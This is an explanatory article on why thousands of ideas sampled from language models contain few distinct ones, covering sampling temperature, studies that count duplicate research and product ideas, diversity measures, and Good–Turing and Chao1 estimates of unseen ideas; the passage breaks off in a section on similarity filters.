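# Duplication and low diversity when language models generate ideas at scale

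## Why people draw thousands of ideas from a language model

People use large language models, which are computer programs that continue text, to come up with ideas for products, research projects, story plots and philosophical arguments. Since generating one more idea takes very little time or money, some users ask for thousands on a single question and plan to keep the few best. However, several thousand responses can contain only a few hundred distinct ideas, repeated in different words, even though each may look new when read alone.

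### From probabilities to a sample

A model does not produce a paragraph in one piece. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every step it computes a score for each token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with only four candidates. A customer wants a refund, and the next token can be "look up the order", "escalate the case", "ask for clarification" or "deny the request", with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

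probability of a token = exp(score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

The computer then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new scores for the longer text. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete. Each answer to a prompt produced this way is called a *sample*.

T in the formula is the *temperature*, a setting that users can often change. In the toy case it has this effect:

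| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token. Near zero, the program picks that token every time and, if nothing else changes, produces the same text on every run. A high temperature makes rarer tokens more likely, but there is a practical limit. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) used language models to invent products for college students and often got unstable output above 1.0. Temperature also never changes the order of the candidate tokens, as the table shows. It acts on tokens rather than ideas, so choosing "large" instead of "big" changes the text but not the idea.

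Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible strings of twenty tokens. Most of these are gibberish and many of the rest paraphrase one another, so the count doesn't show that a model can keep producing new ideas indefinitely. The ideas someone collects depend on which strings the model is likely to produce.

Users can draw many ideas in two basic ways. In *independent sampling*, the user opens a new session for each idea, so the model's input contains none of the others. Every draw comes from the same distribution, and an idea with a probability of one in five will turn up about 800 times in 4,000 draws. In *list sampling*, the user asks for many ideas in one session. The earlier ideas become part of the model's input and change the probabilities of later ones, so the model can avoid repeats, though it may not. The two methods can also be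 combined. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, added the titles of all previous ideas to each new prompt, with an instruction to avoid repeats.

### Where the probabilities come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. A base model has learned only to continue documents, so it may continue a user's instruction as if it were the opening of a text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows this in a side-by-side comparison.

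*Post-training* is all the training that follows pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the main techniques as further training on specific datasets (for an assistant, example answers to imitate) and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones.

*Preference training* is the part of post-training that pushes a model towards answers people like. In the classic version, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict which answer they would favour. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Newer variants skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base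 models, notes that some developers replace human judgements with those of language models that have themselves gone through preference training. Anyone who collects ideas from an ordinary chat product is sampling from a model whose probabilities have been shaped by all of these stages.

### The case for volume

Terwiesch and colleagues treat idea generation as a search in which each idea is like a random draw from a distribution of quality, because nobody knows how good the next one will be. In product development the payoff depends on the best idea found, and a bad idea does little harm because the manager can discard it. On these assumptions, the best idea improves with more draws, a higher average quality, and a wider spread of quality. Spread, which most managers try to reduce, is useful here because a pool of ideas rated three out of ten with a single nine among them is worth more than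 a pool of sixes.

Language models seem well suited to searching through many ideas because each idea costs almost nothing to generate, and average quality need not be lower. Standard estimates put the cost of a human idea in a company at tens to hundreds of dollars, including meetings and travel. Terwiesch and colleagues took 200 product ideas that MBA students had written in 2021 and 200 from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and asked an online panel how likely they would be to buy each product. The average purchase probability was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas when the prompt held no examples, and 49.3% when it included six successful ideas from earlier courses. Of the 40 top-rated ideas, 35 came from the model. Quality varied about as much in each pool, so the model's lead among the top ideas seems to come from its higher average rather than from greater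 variation. Stated willingness to buy measures appeal, but it is a poor measure of originality and would not help in judging philosophical ideas.

This reasoning leads to a strategy that engineers call over-generating and ranking, or over-generating and filtering, in which they draw far more samples than they need and then use a test to pick out the good ones. Si and colleagues built their system around this strategy. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to write 4,000 short research ideas on each topic, expecting that only a small fraction would be good and that they could find those with a ranking program.

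People who drew thousands of ideas from a language model were extending a method that had already worked on problems with definite answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On a collection of mathematics problems, coverage for a small model from Meta rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. By October 2026, drawing many candidates and keeping one was a standard way to raise accuracy, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026).

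Generating many ideas and keeping the best works only if the ideas differ from one another and a filter can separate good ideas from bad ones. Generating a large number of ideas doesn't guarantee either condition. A duplicate is no better than the original, and most of Si and colleagues' 4,000 ideas repeated one already in the pool.

### New ideas and varied sets

The word "original" can refer to two different properties of ideas. *Item novelty* is how new a single idea looks when someone judges it alone. *Set diversity* is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another. Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate similarity between ideas with three products from their study: an adjustable book holder, an adjustable laptop riser, and a strap that fixes a water bottle to a backpack. The holder and the riser are both stands for people who read at an awkward angle, while the strap addresses a different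 problem.

A rater who has never come across any of the three ideas might give each one full marks for novelty, but the set would still hold something closer to two ideas than three. Replacing the strap with a tablet stand could leave the novelty marks just as high while removing nearly all the diversity. A set can also be varied without containing anything new, such as an umbrella, a stapler and a kettle. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) gives the extreme case of a population with one outlier and ninety-nine near-duplicates. A near-duplicate is an idea that restates another idea in the set in different words.

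A reader can see all this at a glance with three ideas, but for thousands, researchers usually have a computer compare *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Closeness is usually measured by *cosine similarity*, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products, and dividing by the geometric length of each list. The result is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts. In the introductory example for Sentence Transformers, a software library that computes embeddings, the library converts three sentences into lists of 384 numbers each. "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" have a similarity of 0.67, though they share almost no words. "He drove to the stadium" scores 0.10 against the first and 0.14 against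 the second. Averaging the similarity over all pairs gives one score for a whole set of texts, and a lower average means more diversity.

Closeness in meaning includes closeness in topic, so an argument and its rebuttal may well count as close in meaning.

A person who sees only one output can't tell whether it duplicates another. For example, the research ideas that Si and colleagues collected included "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting", which proposed having a model give several contradictory answers at once and using the spread of those answers to estimate its uncertainty. A reviewer who read only that idea might find the borrowing from physics fairly fresh. But the same pool held "Quantum Superposition Prompting", which borrows the same image for much the same purpose.

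Boussioux and colleagues found similar evidence in the field, though for websites rather than text. They studied 73 sites that graduate students had built with one AI tool, each for a different business, in a course that gave marks for original design. By their measure, the sites amounted to roughly a dozen different designs. Students' satisfaction, sense of control and opinion of their site's quality showed no detectable link with how unusual the site was among the 73. The researchers did not ask students how original they thought their work was, so the survey does not prove that they misjudged it. But the students had no way to judge it well, because none of them had the other 72 sites for comparison. For text, *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes several studies in which raters found stories written with AI help more creative individually, but the stories were also more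 alike.

### Four thousand arguments about a perfect copy

In an invented example, a researcher wants new arguments about whether an exact duplicate of a person is that person. A machine has recorded the person's body down to the last atom and built the duplicate in another city, with every memory and habit in place. The researcher draws 4,000 short arguments from a single model by independent sampling.

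One sample is an argument that being copied is never survival, because a machine that can make one copy could make two, and two people cannot both be the one original. In another, Anna steps out of a booth in Paris and a booth in Tokyo, and the two Annas shake hands. Nobody can shake hands with herself in that way, the argument goes, so neither is the woman who set out. A third starts from a promise made the day before the scan. If a friend may hold the copy to that promise, then the ordinary practice of holding people to their word already treats the copy as the person who made it.

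The Anna story is a near-duplicate of the first argument with a plot added. Philosophers have known the point about two copies for decades, so a specialist would rate both low on item novelty, while a newcomer might find the Anna story striking. Suppose that 900 of the 4,000 samples (the 900 is invented) rely on some version of that point. Someone who opens a single sample then has a better than one in five chance of seeing it, and no reason to suspect that 899 others repeat it.

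Generating many ideas and then filtering them is harder in philosophy because few tools can do the filtering. Proof checkers can filter mathematical proofs, tests can filter computer programs, and experiments can filter hypotheses. Logic can show that a philosophical argument is invalid, but most disputes are over premises, which no tool can settle.

Even in mathematics, results are poor without a checker. In *Large Language Monkeys*, coverage climbed to 98.44%, so the samples nearly always included a correct answer, but majority voting and reward models mostly failed to select it. With these methods, the largest improvement from drawing a hundred times as many samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%. One reason, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, is that when a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, success levels off at the checker's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right),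 however many samples the user draws.

Those researchers could see what they were missing because their problems came with an answer key. Nobody has one for the question about the copy, and a majority vote would be worse than nothing because it would return the two-copies argument, which the model produces most often. The remaining option is to read the arguments. At a minute each, all 4,000 take about 67 hours, and in the invented set, fifteen of those hours are spent on versions of the two-copies argument.

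## What researchers found when they counted large sets of generated ideas

### Four thousand ideas, two hundred of them distinct

Si and colleagues brought attention to how often a model repeats itself. Their system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The topics were bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. Every idea had to propose a new way of prompting a language model.

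The researchers tried hard to get variety. Besides the running list of earlier titles, each prompt contained six example ideas that they had summarised by hand from published papers, along with the titles and abstracts of ten other papers. These ten were picked at random from a list of relevant papers, so the input changed from draw to draw.

The researchers computed an embedding for every idea and compared it with all earlier ideas on the same topic. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity with any earlier one exceeded 0.8, a cut-off they chose after inspecting pairs by eye. The *distinct ideas* in a set are those left after merging near-duplicates under a stated rule like this one. About 200 remained per topic, or 5% of the samples, though a different cut-off would have given a different total. As the model generated more ideas, the share of distinct ideas in each new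 batch fell, and the running total eventually flattened out.

The model was given the earlier titles, so blind drawing can't explain the repetition. But a title conveys little of an idea, and a model can easily put a new title on an old one. In the invented example about the perfect copy, the researcher supplied no titles. If 5% of those 4,000 arguments were distinct, the set would contain 200 distinct arguments (this figure is also invented).

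Other researchers have since used the same kind of count. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) measures diversity by the percentage of ideas that remain after an embedding filter.

### Why experts still found the ideas novel

Si and colleagues built their pool of ideas to compare the model with human experts. They paid 49 researchers $300 each to write one idea within ten days, and matched each idea with a model idea on the same topic. A language model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style to hide their source. Then 79 expert reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which were human. Novelty averaged 4.84 for the human ideas, 5.64 for the model ideas ranked highest by a program, and 5.81 for model ideas selected by hand by one of the study's researchers. The model ideas scored higher whether the analysis treated each review, each idea or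 each reviewer as one data point.

Ideas from a pool with 95% repetition could do so well because the reviewers scored the novelty of individual ideas and never saw the pool, whereas the duplicate count measures the diversity of the whole set. Each group had 49 ideas, between four and eleven per topic, and the model's came from the 200 or so left after duplicates were removed. No reviewer read more than seven ideas. They also judged novelty against published research, and in 80 of the 298 reviews they linked to existing papers to argue that a method was not new. An idea could therefore get a high mark even if the pool contained nineteen restatements of it, which is the average when 4,000 samples hold 200 distinct ideas.

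A second researcher who gives the same model a similar prompt will probably get many of the same 200 ideas. An idea that is absent from the literature may therefore still be easy for other researchers to get from the model.

The evidence for the novelty result is also weaker than the evidence for the count. Of the 49 human writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea at about the top 43% of their past ideas, so the model's ideas were compared with these experts' ordinary work. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked whether one half's best and worst ideas matched the other's, agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% by chance.

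Terwiesch and colleagues found the opposite for the novelty of individual ideas. They asked an online panel how novel each of their 400 product ideas was compared with products the raters had seen, on a five-point scale that they converted to percentages. The students' ideas averaged 40.6%. GPT-4's ideas averaged 36.7% when the prompt held no examples and 36.1% when it did. The results probably disagree partly because Si and colleagues showed their reviewers the top of a sorted pool, while the panel rated GPT-4's product ideas unsorted. The studies also used different judges and topics. They don't show whether a model's individual ideas are generally more or less novel than a person's, but the results on repetition within a set agree much better.

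### Model ideas compared with people's ideas

All 400 ideas in the product study are for cheap goods for college students, so some similarity is unavoidable. Terwiesch and colleagues used the students' own ideas as a baseline. The average cosine similarity between two ideas was 0.221 for the students, 0.414 for GPT-4 without examples in the prompt, and 0.428 for GPT-4 with them. The examples, which had raised the purchase ratings of GPT-4's ideas, also made the ideas slightly more alike.

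Most of the difference seems to lie in the products themselves rather than in the tone GPT-4 uses to describe them. To check whether the embeddings were picking up a uniform tone, the researchers had a language model rephrase all 400 ideas and measured them again. Of the original gap, 80% remained for the ideas generated without examples and 90% for the others.

The researchers also looked at what the students found that GPT-4 did not, dividing the ideas at the median for purchase appeal and at the median for novelty. The students and GPT-4 had exactly the same number of ideas above both medians. GPT-4 had more ideas that were appealing but familiar, and the students had more that were novel but unappealing. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the lower its purchase rating tended to be. The ideas GPT-4 missed might therefore matter little to a product manager, but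 this is less reassuring for a philosopher, since an argument can be good even if hardly anyone likes it.

To see whether the pattern went beyond student products, Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from three earlier studies and compared them with their own. One study had two parts, in which participants proposed problems and then solutions for an economy that reuses its materials. In another, people and GPT-4 listed the consequences of imagined events, and the third collected new uses for everyday objects. The table gives the average similarity within each set, with a range where the original researchers tried several prompts.

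| Task | Model | People's ideas | Model's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for students | GPT-4 | 0.221 | 0.414–0.428 |
| Problems in a circular economy | GPT-4 | 0.254 | 0.448–0.642 |
| Solutions for a circular economy | GPT-4 | 0.382 | 0.559–0.678 |
| Consequences of imagined events | GPT-4 | 0.112 | 0.270 |
| New uses for objects | GPT-3 | 0.172 | 0.190 |

The model's ideas were more alike than the people's ideas in every row. Two other measures, one based on the distance from the average idea and one on the links needed to connect all the ideas, gave the same result in all 32 comparisons. The size of the gap varies widely, however, and it is small in the last row. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are also old models now. Each human set pools the ideas of many people (50 students in the first row, 151 adults in the fourth), so the table compares a group with a single model. That comparison is fair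 for someone choosing where to get a thousand ideas, but it does not show that a model is more repetitive than one person.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, looked at the ideas of a whole group separately from those of each individual. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time, and did the same in 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Like the people, the model could see its own earlier ideas within a session.

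Deng and colleagues doubted that embeddings reliably measure how similar two ideas are. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit, worded differently, had a similarity of only 0.37. GPT-4o's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. The researchers therefore had a language model sort every idea by the kind of fitness it served (nine categories), the psychological need it met (nine) and the form of the product (ten), which gives 810 possible combinations. The people's 990 ideas covered 208 of these combinations, and GPT-4o's ideas covered 89.

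When they applied an embedding measure to the same ideas, the standardised gap between people and the model was two to three times larger than when they used categories. This fits poorly with the rephrasing test, in which wording accounted for at most a fifth of the gap. Both results may be right, because categories also miss differences. For example, two quite dissimilar motivational wearables for runners would count as one combination. People's ideas were more diverse than the model's on both measures, but the size of the gap depended on the measure.

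Deng and colleagues then counted how many new categories each successive idea added within a session. The rate was almost the same for people (1.020 per idea) and for GPT-4o (1.023). A single GPT-4o session covered about as wide a range as a single person did, so the shortfall in diversity did not arise within sessions.

### Fresh sessions that begin in the same place

The researchers looked only at each participant's first idea, before anyone could build on earlier answers. They repeatedly drew groups of ten participants and counted how many different categories each group's ideas covered. The lowest possible count is three, when all ten ideas fall into the same three categories. The average was 14.29 for groups of ten people and 8.71 for groups of ten GPT-4o sessions. Every new session starts from the same model, without the differences in jobs, hobbies and memories that people bring.

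This weakness affects independent sampling most, because every idea it produces is a first idea. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, measured the weakness on a larger scale with newer models. They distilled 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training procedure or a way of evaluating answers. They gave the full list to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked each for three blocks that would make a novel and feasible research project. Each model did this 300 times in separate calls, with the list reshuffled every time. There are 3,353,896 ways to choose three blocks from 273.

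They summarised each set by its *effective number of ideas*: the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread as the uneven set actually observed. Their version, the Vendi score, works as follows. Two ideas get a similarity of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 if they share zero, one, two or three blocks. The 300 ideas then give a table of 300 rows and 300 columns. After dividing every entry by 300, one computes the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that show how much of the set lies along each independent direction of variation. They add up to 1, so one can treat them as shares λ, and the score is

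effective number of ideas = exp(− the sum of λ × ln λ over all shares)

If the 300 ideas consisted of fifty groups of six identical ideas, and no two groups shared a block, each group would contribute one share of 1/50 and the score would be 50. If all 300 ideas were identical, the score would be 1.

| How the 300 combinations arose | Blocks used, of 273 | Effective number of ideas | Ideas sharing two or more blocks with another |
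|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, separate calls | 85 | 56.5 | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, separate calls | 118 | 97.4 | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one session | 235 | 197.9 | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one session | 120 | 182.7 | 94.0% |
| Random choice | 266 | 250.4 | 8.0% |

With separate calls, Claude's 300 answers were about as varied as 56 unrelated ones, and more than two thirds of the list never appeared in them. Both models often chose interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a language model, and especially sparse autoencoders, a tool for that study. Of all the distinct triples that either model chose in separate calls, 4.95% appeared in both sets, whereas two random sets of 300 would almost never share even one. Adding a second model therefore brings in new ideas, but they overlap with the first model's more than a second random draw would.

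When the models could see all their previous choices, Claude's score more than tripled and Gemini's nearly doubled. In fresh sessions, the models kept making the same choices even though they could produce a wide range.

The scores of 56.5 out of 300 and 200 out of 4,000 don't show that newer models repeat themselves less. The sets differ in size, and choosing from a menu is much easier to score than writing freely. Partial overlap also lowers the Vendi score, while the rule of Si and colleagues counts each idea as either a duplicate or new. Artiles and colleagues also had a stake in the result, because they compared the model runs with their own method of choosing blocks, which scored 225.2, and two of them founded a company that sells research-discovery tools. However, they did report the one-session runs, which make the models look considerably better.

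### The kinds of idea that models overproduce

Two ideas can have different subjects but the same structure. In the invented set about the perfect copy, one sample might reconcile bodily and psychological accounts of identity, and another might reconcile legal and religious ones. Their embeddings could be far apart, but a reader who sees forty such reconciliations will notice the pattern.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) counted moves of this kind. They took 11,683 published papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, and used a language model to restate the core idea of each as a motivation and a method. For every paper, they also reconstructed a list of four to eight earlier works that could have led to it. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models and asked each for a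 new research idea. Each paper therefore had one human idea and nine machine ideas with the same starting material.

GPT-5.4-mini, which was also one of the nine models, then labelled every idea using a list of seven reasons for doing the research, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or a risk of failure, and a list of seven kinds of method. On 150 test papers, its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers.

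Most of the difference came from the models' habit of connecting existing work. Across the nine models, 47.1% to 64.2% of ideas started from the observation that two bodies of work were disconnected and needed a bridge, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of the machine ideas, compared with 5.1% of the human ideas.

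Chen and colleagues report how evenly ideas are spread over the seven labels as an entropy from 0 (every idea has the same label) to 1 (all labels are equally common). Raising 7 to the power of this score gives an effective number of labels. Among reasons for doing research, that number is about 6.1 for the human papers and 2.9 to 4.4 for the models. Among methods, it is about 6.0 for the human papers and 4.1 to 5.5 for the models, so the models were narrower mainly in their reasons for doing research.

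The habit is also visible in the verbs that describe ideas from two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers reduced each proposal to one sentence and recorded the operation it proposed. That operation was "integrate" in 34.2% of the machine ideas and 2.35% of the human ones, and "replace" in 0.92% of the machine ideas and 9.13% of the human ones. The human papers more often changed one faulty component or assumption.

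Ideas from Qwen and DeepSeek were also more similar to each other than to the human idea based on the same earlier works. Their average similarity to each other was 0.83, while the human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to Qwen's and 0.78 to DeepSeek's.

The task itself may have encouraged bridging. Giving a model half a dozen abstracts and asking it to find gaps across them almost invites it to connect the papers, whereas the human researchers had years of reading, failed experiments and conversations to draw on. Chen and colleagues tried other wordings and found the same preference, and summaries of the full papers did not bring the two models they tested any closer to the human pattern. The prompt's wording is therefore probably not the cause, but every version still began with a few related papers. The human sample also includes only ideas that became published papers, and raw ideas from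 a researcher's notebook might include more bridges. Because the corpus covers the sciences, the percentages can't be assumed to hold for philosophy.

The labelling model scored each proposal from 0 to 3 for how precisely it identified a mechanism or limiting factor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human papers (2.60 against 2.56), and its phrasing was less generic. Even so, 35% of its ideas would need a different label to match the human mix of motivations.

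Bridging got worse when the researchers turned on reasoning, the mode in which a model works through the problem before answering. It rose from 49.7% to 71.1% of ideas for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two models they tested with and without reasoning.

### Old and new models

Several of the best-known numbers come from models that few people would choose today. The 200 distinct ideas came from a June 2024 Claude model, the 0.414 figure came from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the reanalysis of earlier studies covered only GPT-3 and GPT-4. The work on building blocks and on types of research idea used models from 2026, so newer models also produce a narrow range of ideas. It is harder to tell whether the problem has become better or worse.

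Terwiesch and colleagues compared eight further models with the original GPT-4. Each model produced 2,000 product ideas in batches of 100, and its diversity score was 1 minus the average similarity of 100 ideas drawn at random. The students scored 0.773 and GPT-4 without examples scored 0.585. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, came close to the students with 0.756, and two models from early 2025, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini Pro 2.0, both scored 0.752. o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, came last with 0.495, and a disproportionate number of its ideas were desk organisers. Most of the later models scored higher than the original GPT-4, but scores did not rise steadily with release date.

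The evidence from Deng and colleagues points the other way. In August 2026 they repeated their fitness study with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model from OpenAI. Groups of ten first ideas covered 4.22 categories on average, compared with 8.71 for GPT-4o and 14.29 for people. Since the minimum is three, the ten sessions must mostly have started with the same type of product, for the same purpose and the same need. Across all 990 ideas per model, GPT-5.6 Sol covered 68 combinations and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 63, compared with 89 for GPT-4o and 208 for people.

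The two studies may not contradict each other. Terwiesch and colleagues asked for 100 ideas at a time, so the model could avoid repeating ideas it had already listed. Deng and colleagues started a new session after every ten ideas, and their starkest figure covers only first ideas. Newer models may have become better at varying a long list while their first ideas became more uniform. This is a guess based on two product categories, and Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with low reasoning effort, so another setting might give different results. Still, someone who draws thousands of samples in fresh sessions has no reason to expect a newer model alone to fix the repetition.

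A limited search found no study that repeated the 4,000-idea count with a model from 2025 or 2026. The experiments on 2026 models used 300 combinations, 990 product ideas or one idea per set of papers, so they can't show what happens in the third or fourth thousand. Terwiesch and colleagues generated 2,000 ideas with each model they tested, and some of those models were from early 2025. But in that comparison they measured the average similarity of 100 ideas at a time and did not count how many of the 2,000 were distinct. The 5% figure therefore comes from one 2024 model under one rule, and the rate for a current model could be higher or lower.

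## Estimating how many new ideas further sampling will bring

A researcher who has found 200 distinct arguments in 4,000 samples has to decide whether to draw another 4,000. How often each argument has appeared so far is better evidence than the total of 200, which could come from a model with no new arguments left to generate or from one with hundreds of rare ones left.

### The discovery curve

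The *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct ideas found against the number of samples drawn. It rises steeply at first, when nearly every sample is new, and flattens as repeats take over. For independent sampling, its expected shape follows from the probabilities of the ideas. If an idea has probability p, a single draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it has turned up at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n, and adding these chances gives the height of the curve:

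expected number of distinct ideas after n samples = the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^n over all ideas

An idea that the model produces on average once in 1,000 samples has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 4,000 samples. For an idea that comes up once in 40,000 samples, the chance is about 10%.

Two invented models show how much the spread of probabilities matters. The even model can produce 200 arguments about the perfect copy, all equally likely. The long-tailed model has 100 common arguments, which share 97.5% of the probability equally, and 1,000 rare ones, which share the remaining 2.5%. The formula gives these expected totals:

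| Samples drawn | Even model | Long-tailed model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 127 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 125 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 195 |
| 8,000 | 200 | 281 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 732 |

After 4,000 samples the two models' totals are almost the same, but the next 4,000 add about 86 new arguments from the long-tailed model and none from the even one. The even model's curve is flat from about the thousandth sample. The long-tailed curve also looks fairly flat by then, gaining only one new argument for every 43 samples between 1,000 and 4,000, but it keeps rising for a very long time.

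### Estimates from ideas that appear once or twice

After 4,000 samples, the even model has produced each argument about twenty times and almost certainly none just once, while the long-tailed model has produced about 90 arguments exactly once. If many ideas have appeared only once, there are probably others about as rare that have not appeared yet.

Good–Turing estimation turns this into a number. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had broken codes during the war. Linguists use it to estimate how likely the next word of a text is to be one they have not met before. The formula is short:

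chance that the next sample is new ≈ ideas seen exactly once ÷ samples drawn

Suppose that 40 of the 200 distinct arguments in the running example appeared once and 20 appeared twice (both figures are invented). The other 140 then account for 3,920 of the 4,000 samples. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample will be a new argument is 40/4,000, or 1%.

If we remove one of the 4,000 samples at random, there is a 1% chance that its idea doesn't occur among the other 3,999, because only 40 of the samples contain an idea that appeared once. The next sample from the model is in almost the same position relative to the existing 4,000, so its chance of bringing a new idea is also about 1%. This estimate is rough because the counts are small, and a standard formula for its error gives a 95% range of about 0.6% to 1.4%.

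Good–Turing estimates the combined probability of all unseen ideas, but not how many ideas share it. For that, ecologists who count species often use Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, who proposed it in 1984:

number of unseen ideas ≥ (ideas seen once)² ÷ (2 × ideas seen twice)

In the running example this gives 40² / (2 × 20) = 40 unseen arguments, so the model could produce at least 240 distinct arguments in response to this prompt. If only 5 arguments had appeared twice, there would be an estimated 160 unseen arguments, but the Good–Turing estimate would still be 1%. That 1% would be spread over more arguments, so each would be harder to find.

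Chao1 gives a minimum because it follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let m = n × p be the expected number of times an idea appears in the whole set. For rare ideas and many samples, the chances of seeing an idea zero times, once and twice are close to e^−m, m × e^−m and m² × e^−m / 2. Summing each of these over all ideas and applying the inequality shows that the square of the expected number seen once is at most twice the product of the expected number seen twice and the expected number unseen. Rearranging gives Chao1. The two sides are equal only when all the ideas are equally likely, or when the unequal ones are so common that they hardly affect the three counts. If the rare ideas vary in probability, the expected number of unseen ideas is larger than the bound. The bound holds for expected counts, so chance can still make the estimate too high in a particular set.

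For the long-tailed model, the method gives an accurate estimate from average counts but can be far off in a single run. On average, 4,000 samples from this model contain 90.5 arguments seen once and 4.5 seen twice. These counts give an estimate of 905 unseen arguments, which is the true number because the rare arguments in the model are all equally likely. But in a single run, the number of arguments seen twice must be a whole number. With 90 arguments seen once, the estimate would be 1,350 if three others were seen twice and 675 if six were.

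In the running example, the two estimates together imply that another 4,000 samples should turn up about 25 new arguments if exactly 40 unseen arguments share the 1% equally. If there are many more than 40, the number of new arguments could approach 4,000 × 1% = 40, but it should not exceed that by much, because the chance of finding something new can only fall as sampling goes on. The next 4,000 samples would therefore produce one new argument for every 100 to 160 draws, compared with one for every 20 in the first 4,000.

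Researchers used repetition to estimate the supply of ideas before they could sample from language models. In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2009) analysed five sets of ideas for new products and businesses, 1,368 in all, from people who worked in parallel without seeing one another's suggestions. They estimated that the most narrowly defined subject allowed about 1,000 unique ideas and the broader ones more than 2,000. These totals far exceed the few hundred ideas in an average set, so they depend heavily on the estimation method. They also depend on what the researchers counted as the same idea, and can't be compared directly with the 200 that Si and colleagues found.

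### When samples depend on earlier samples

Both estimates assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. The researcher therefore has to keep the same model version and temperature throughout, and no sample may influence another. The prompt has to either stay the same or vary at random by a fixed procedure. If a program picks ten background papers at random for each prompt, as Si and colleagues' did, all the samples still come from one distribution, which is the average of the distributions for each possible selection of papers.

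They also fed the titles of earlier ideas back into the prompt, which does break the assumption. Each new title changes the next prompt, so the model's probabilities differ between the tenth idea and the four-thousandth. If the titles work as intended, common ideas appear less often than they would in fresh sessions, and the counts of ideas seen once and twice partly reflect how well the model avoids repeats.

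The same problem is more obvious with list sampling. If a single list of 100 ideas has no repeats, every idea has been seen once and none twice. Good–Turing would then put the chance of a new idea at 100%, and Chao1 would divide by zero. But the list may have no repeats only because the prompt forbade them, and a second list from a fresh session could contain mostly the same ideas.

The remedy is to treat each session as one draw, much as ecologists record which species occur in each plot of land instead of counting individual animals. To estimate how many new ideas the next session will bring, the researcher divides the number of ideas found in only one session by the number of sessions, ignoring repeats within a session. In a hypothetical example with 40 sessions and 120 ideas that each occur in only one of them, the next session should add about three new ideas. If a program feeds back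 every earlier title, the whole run counts as one session, so the researcher would need to repeat the run from the start several times.

Even when samples depend on one another, the share of new ideas in the latest batch shows how often the procedure is currently producing new ones. The falling share that Si and colleagues reported is therefore good evidence that their program was running out of ideas that could pass their filter, but it doesn't give the total number of ideas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have produced on the topic.

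### A plateau caused by the filter

The filter can also flatten the curve. Si and colleagues rejected any idea that matched even one earlier idea, so a genuinely new idea becomes more likely to exceed the similarity cut-off by chance as the pool grows.

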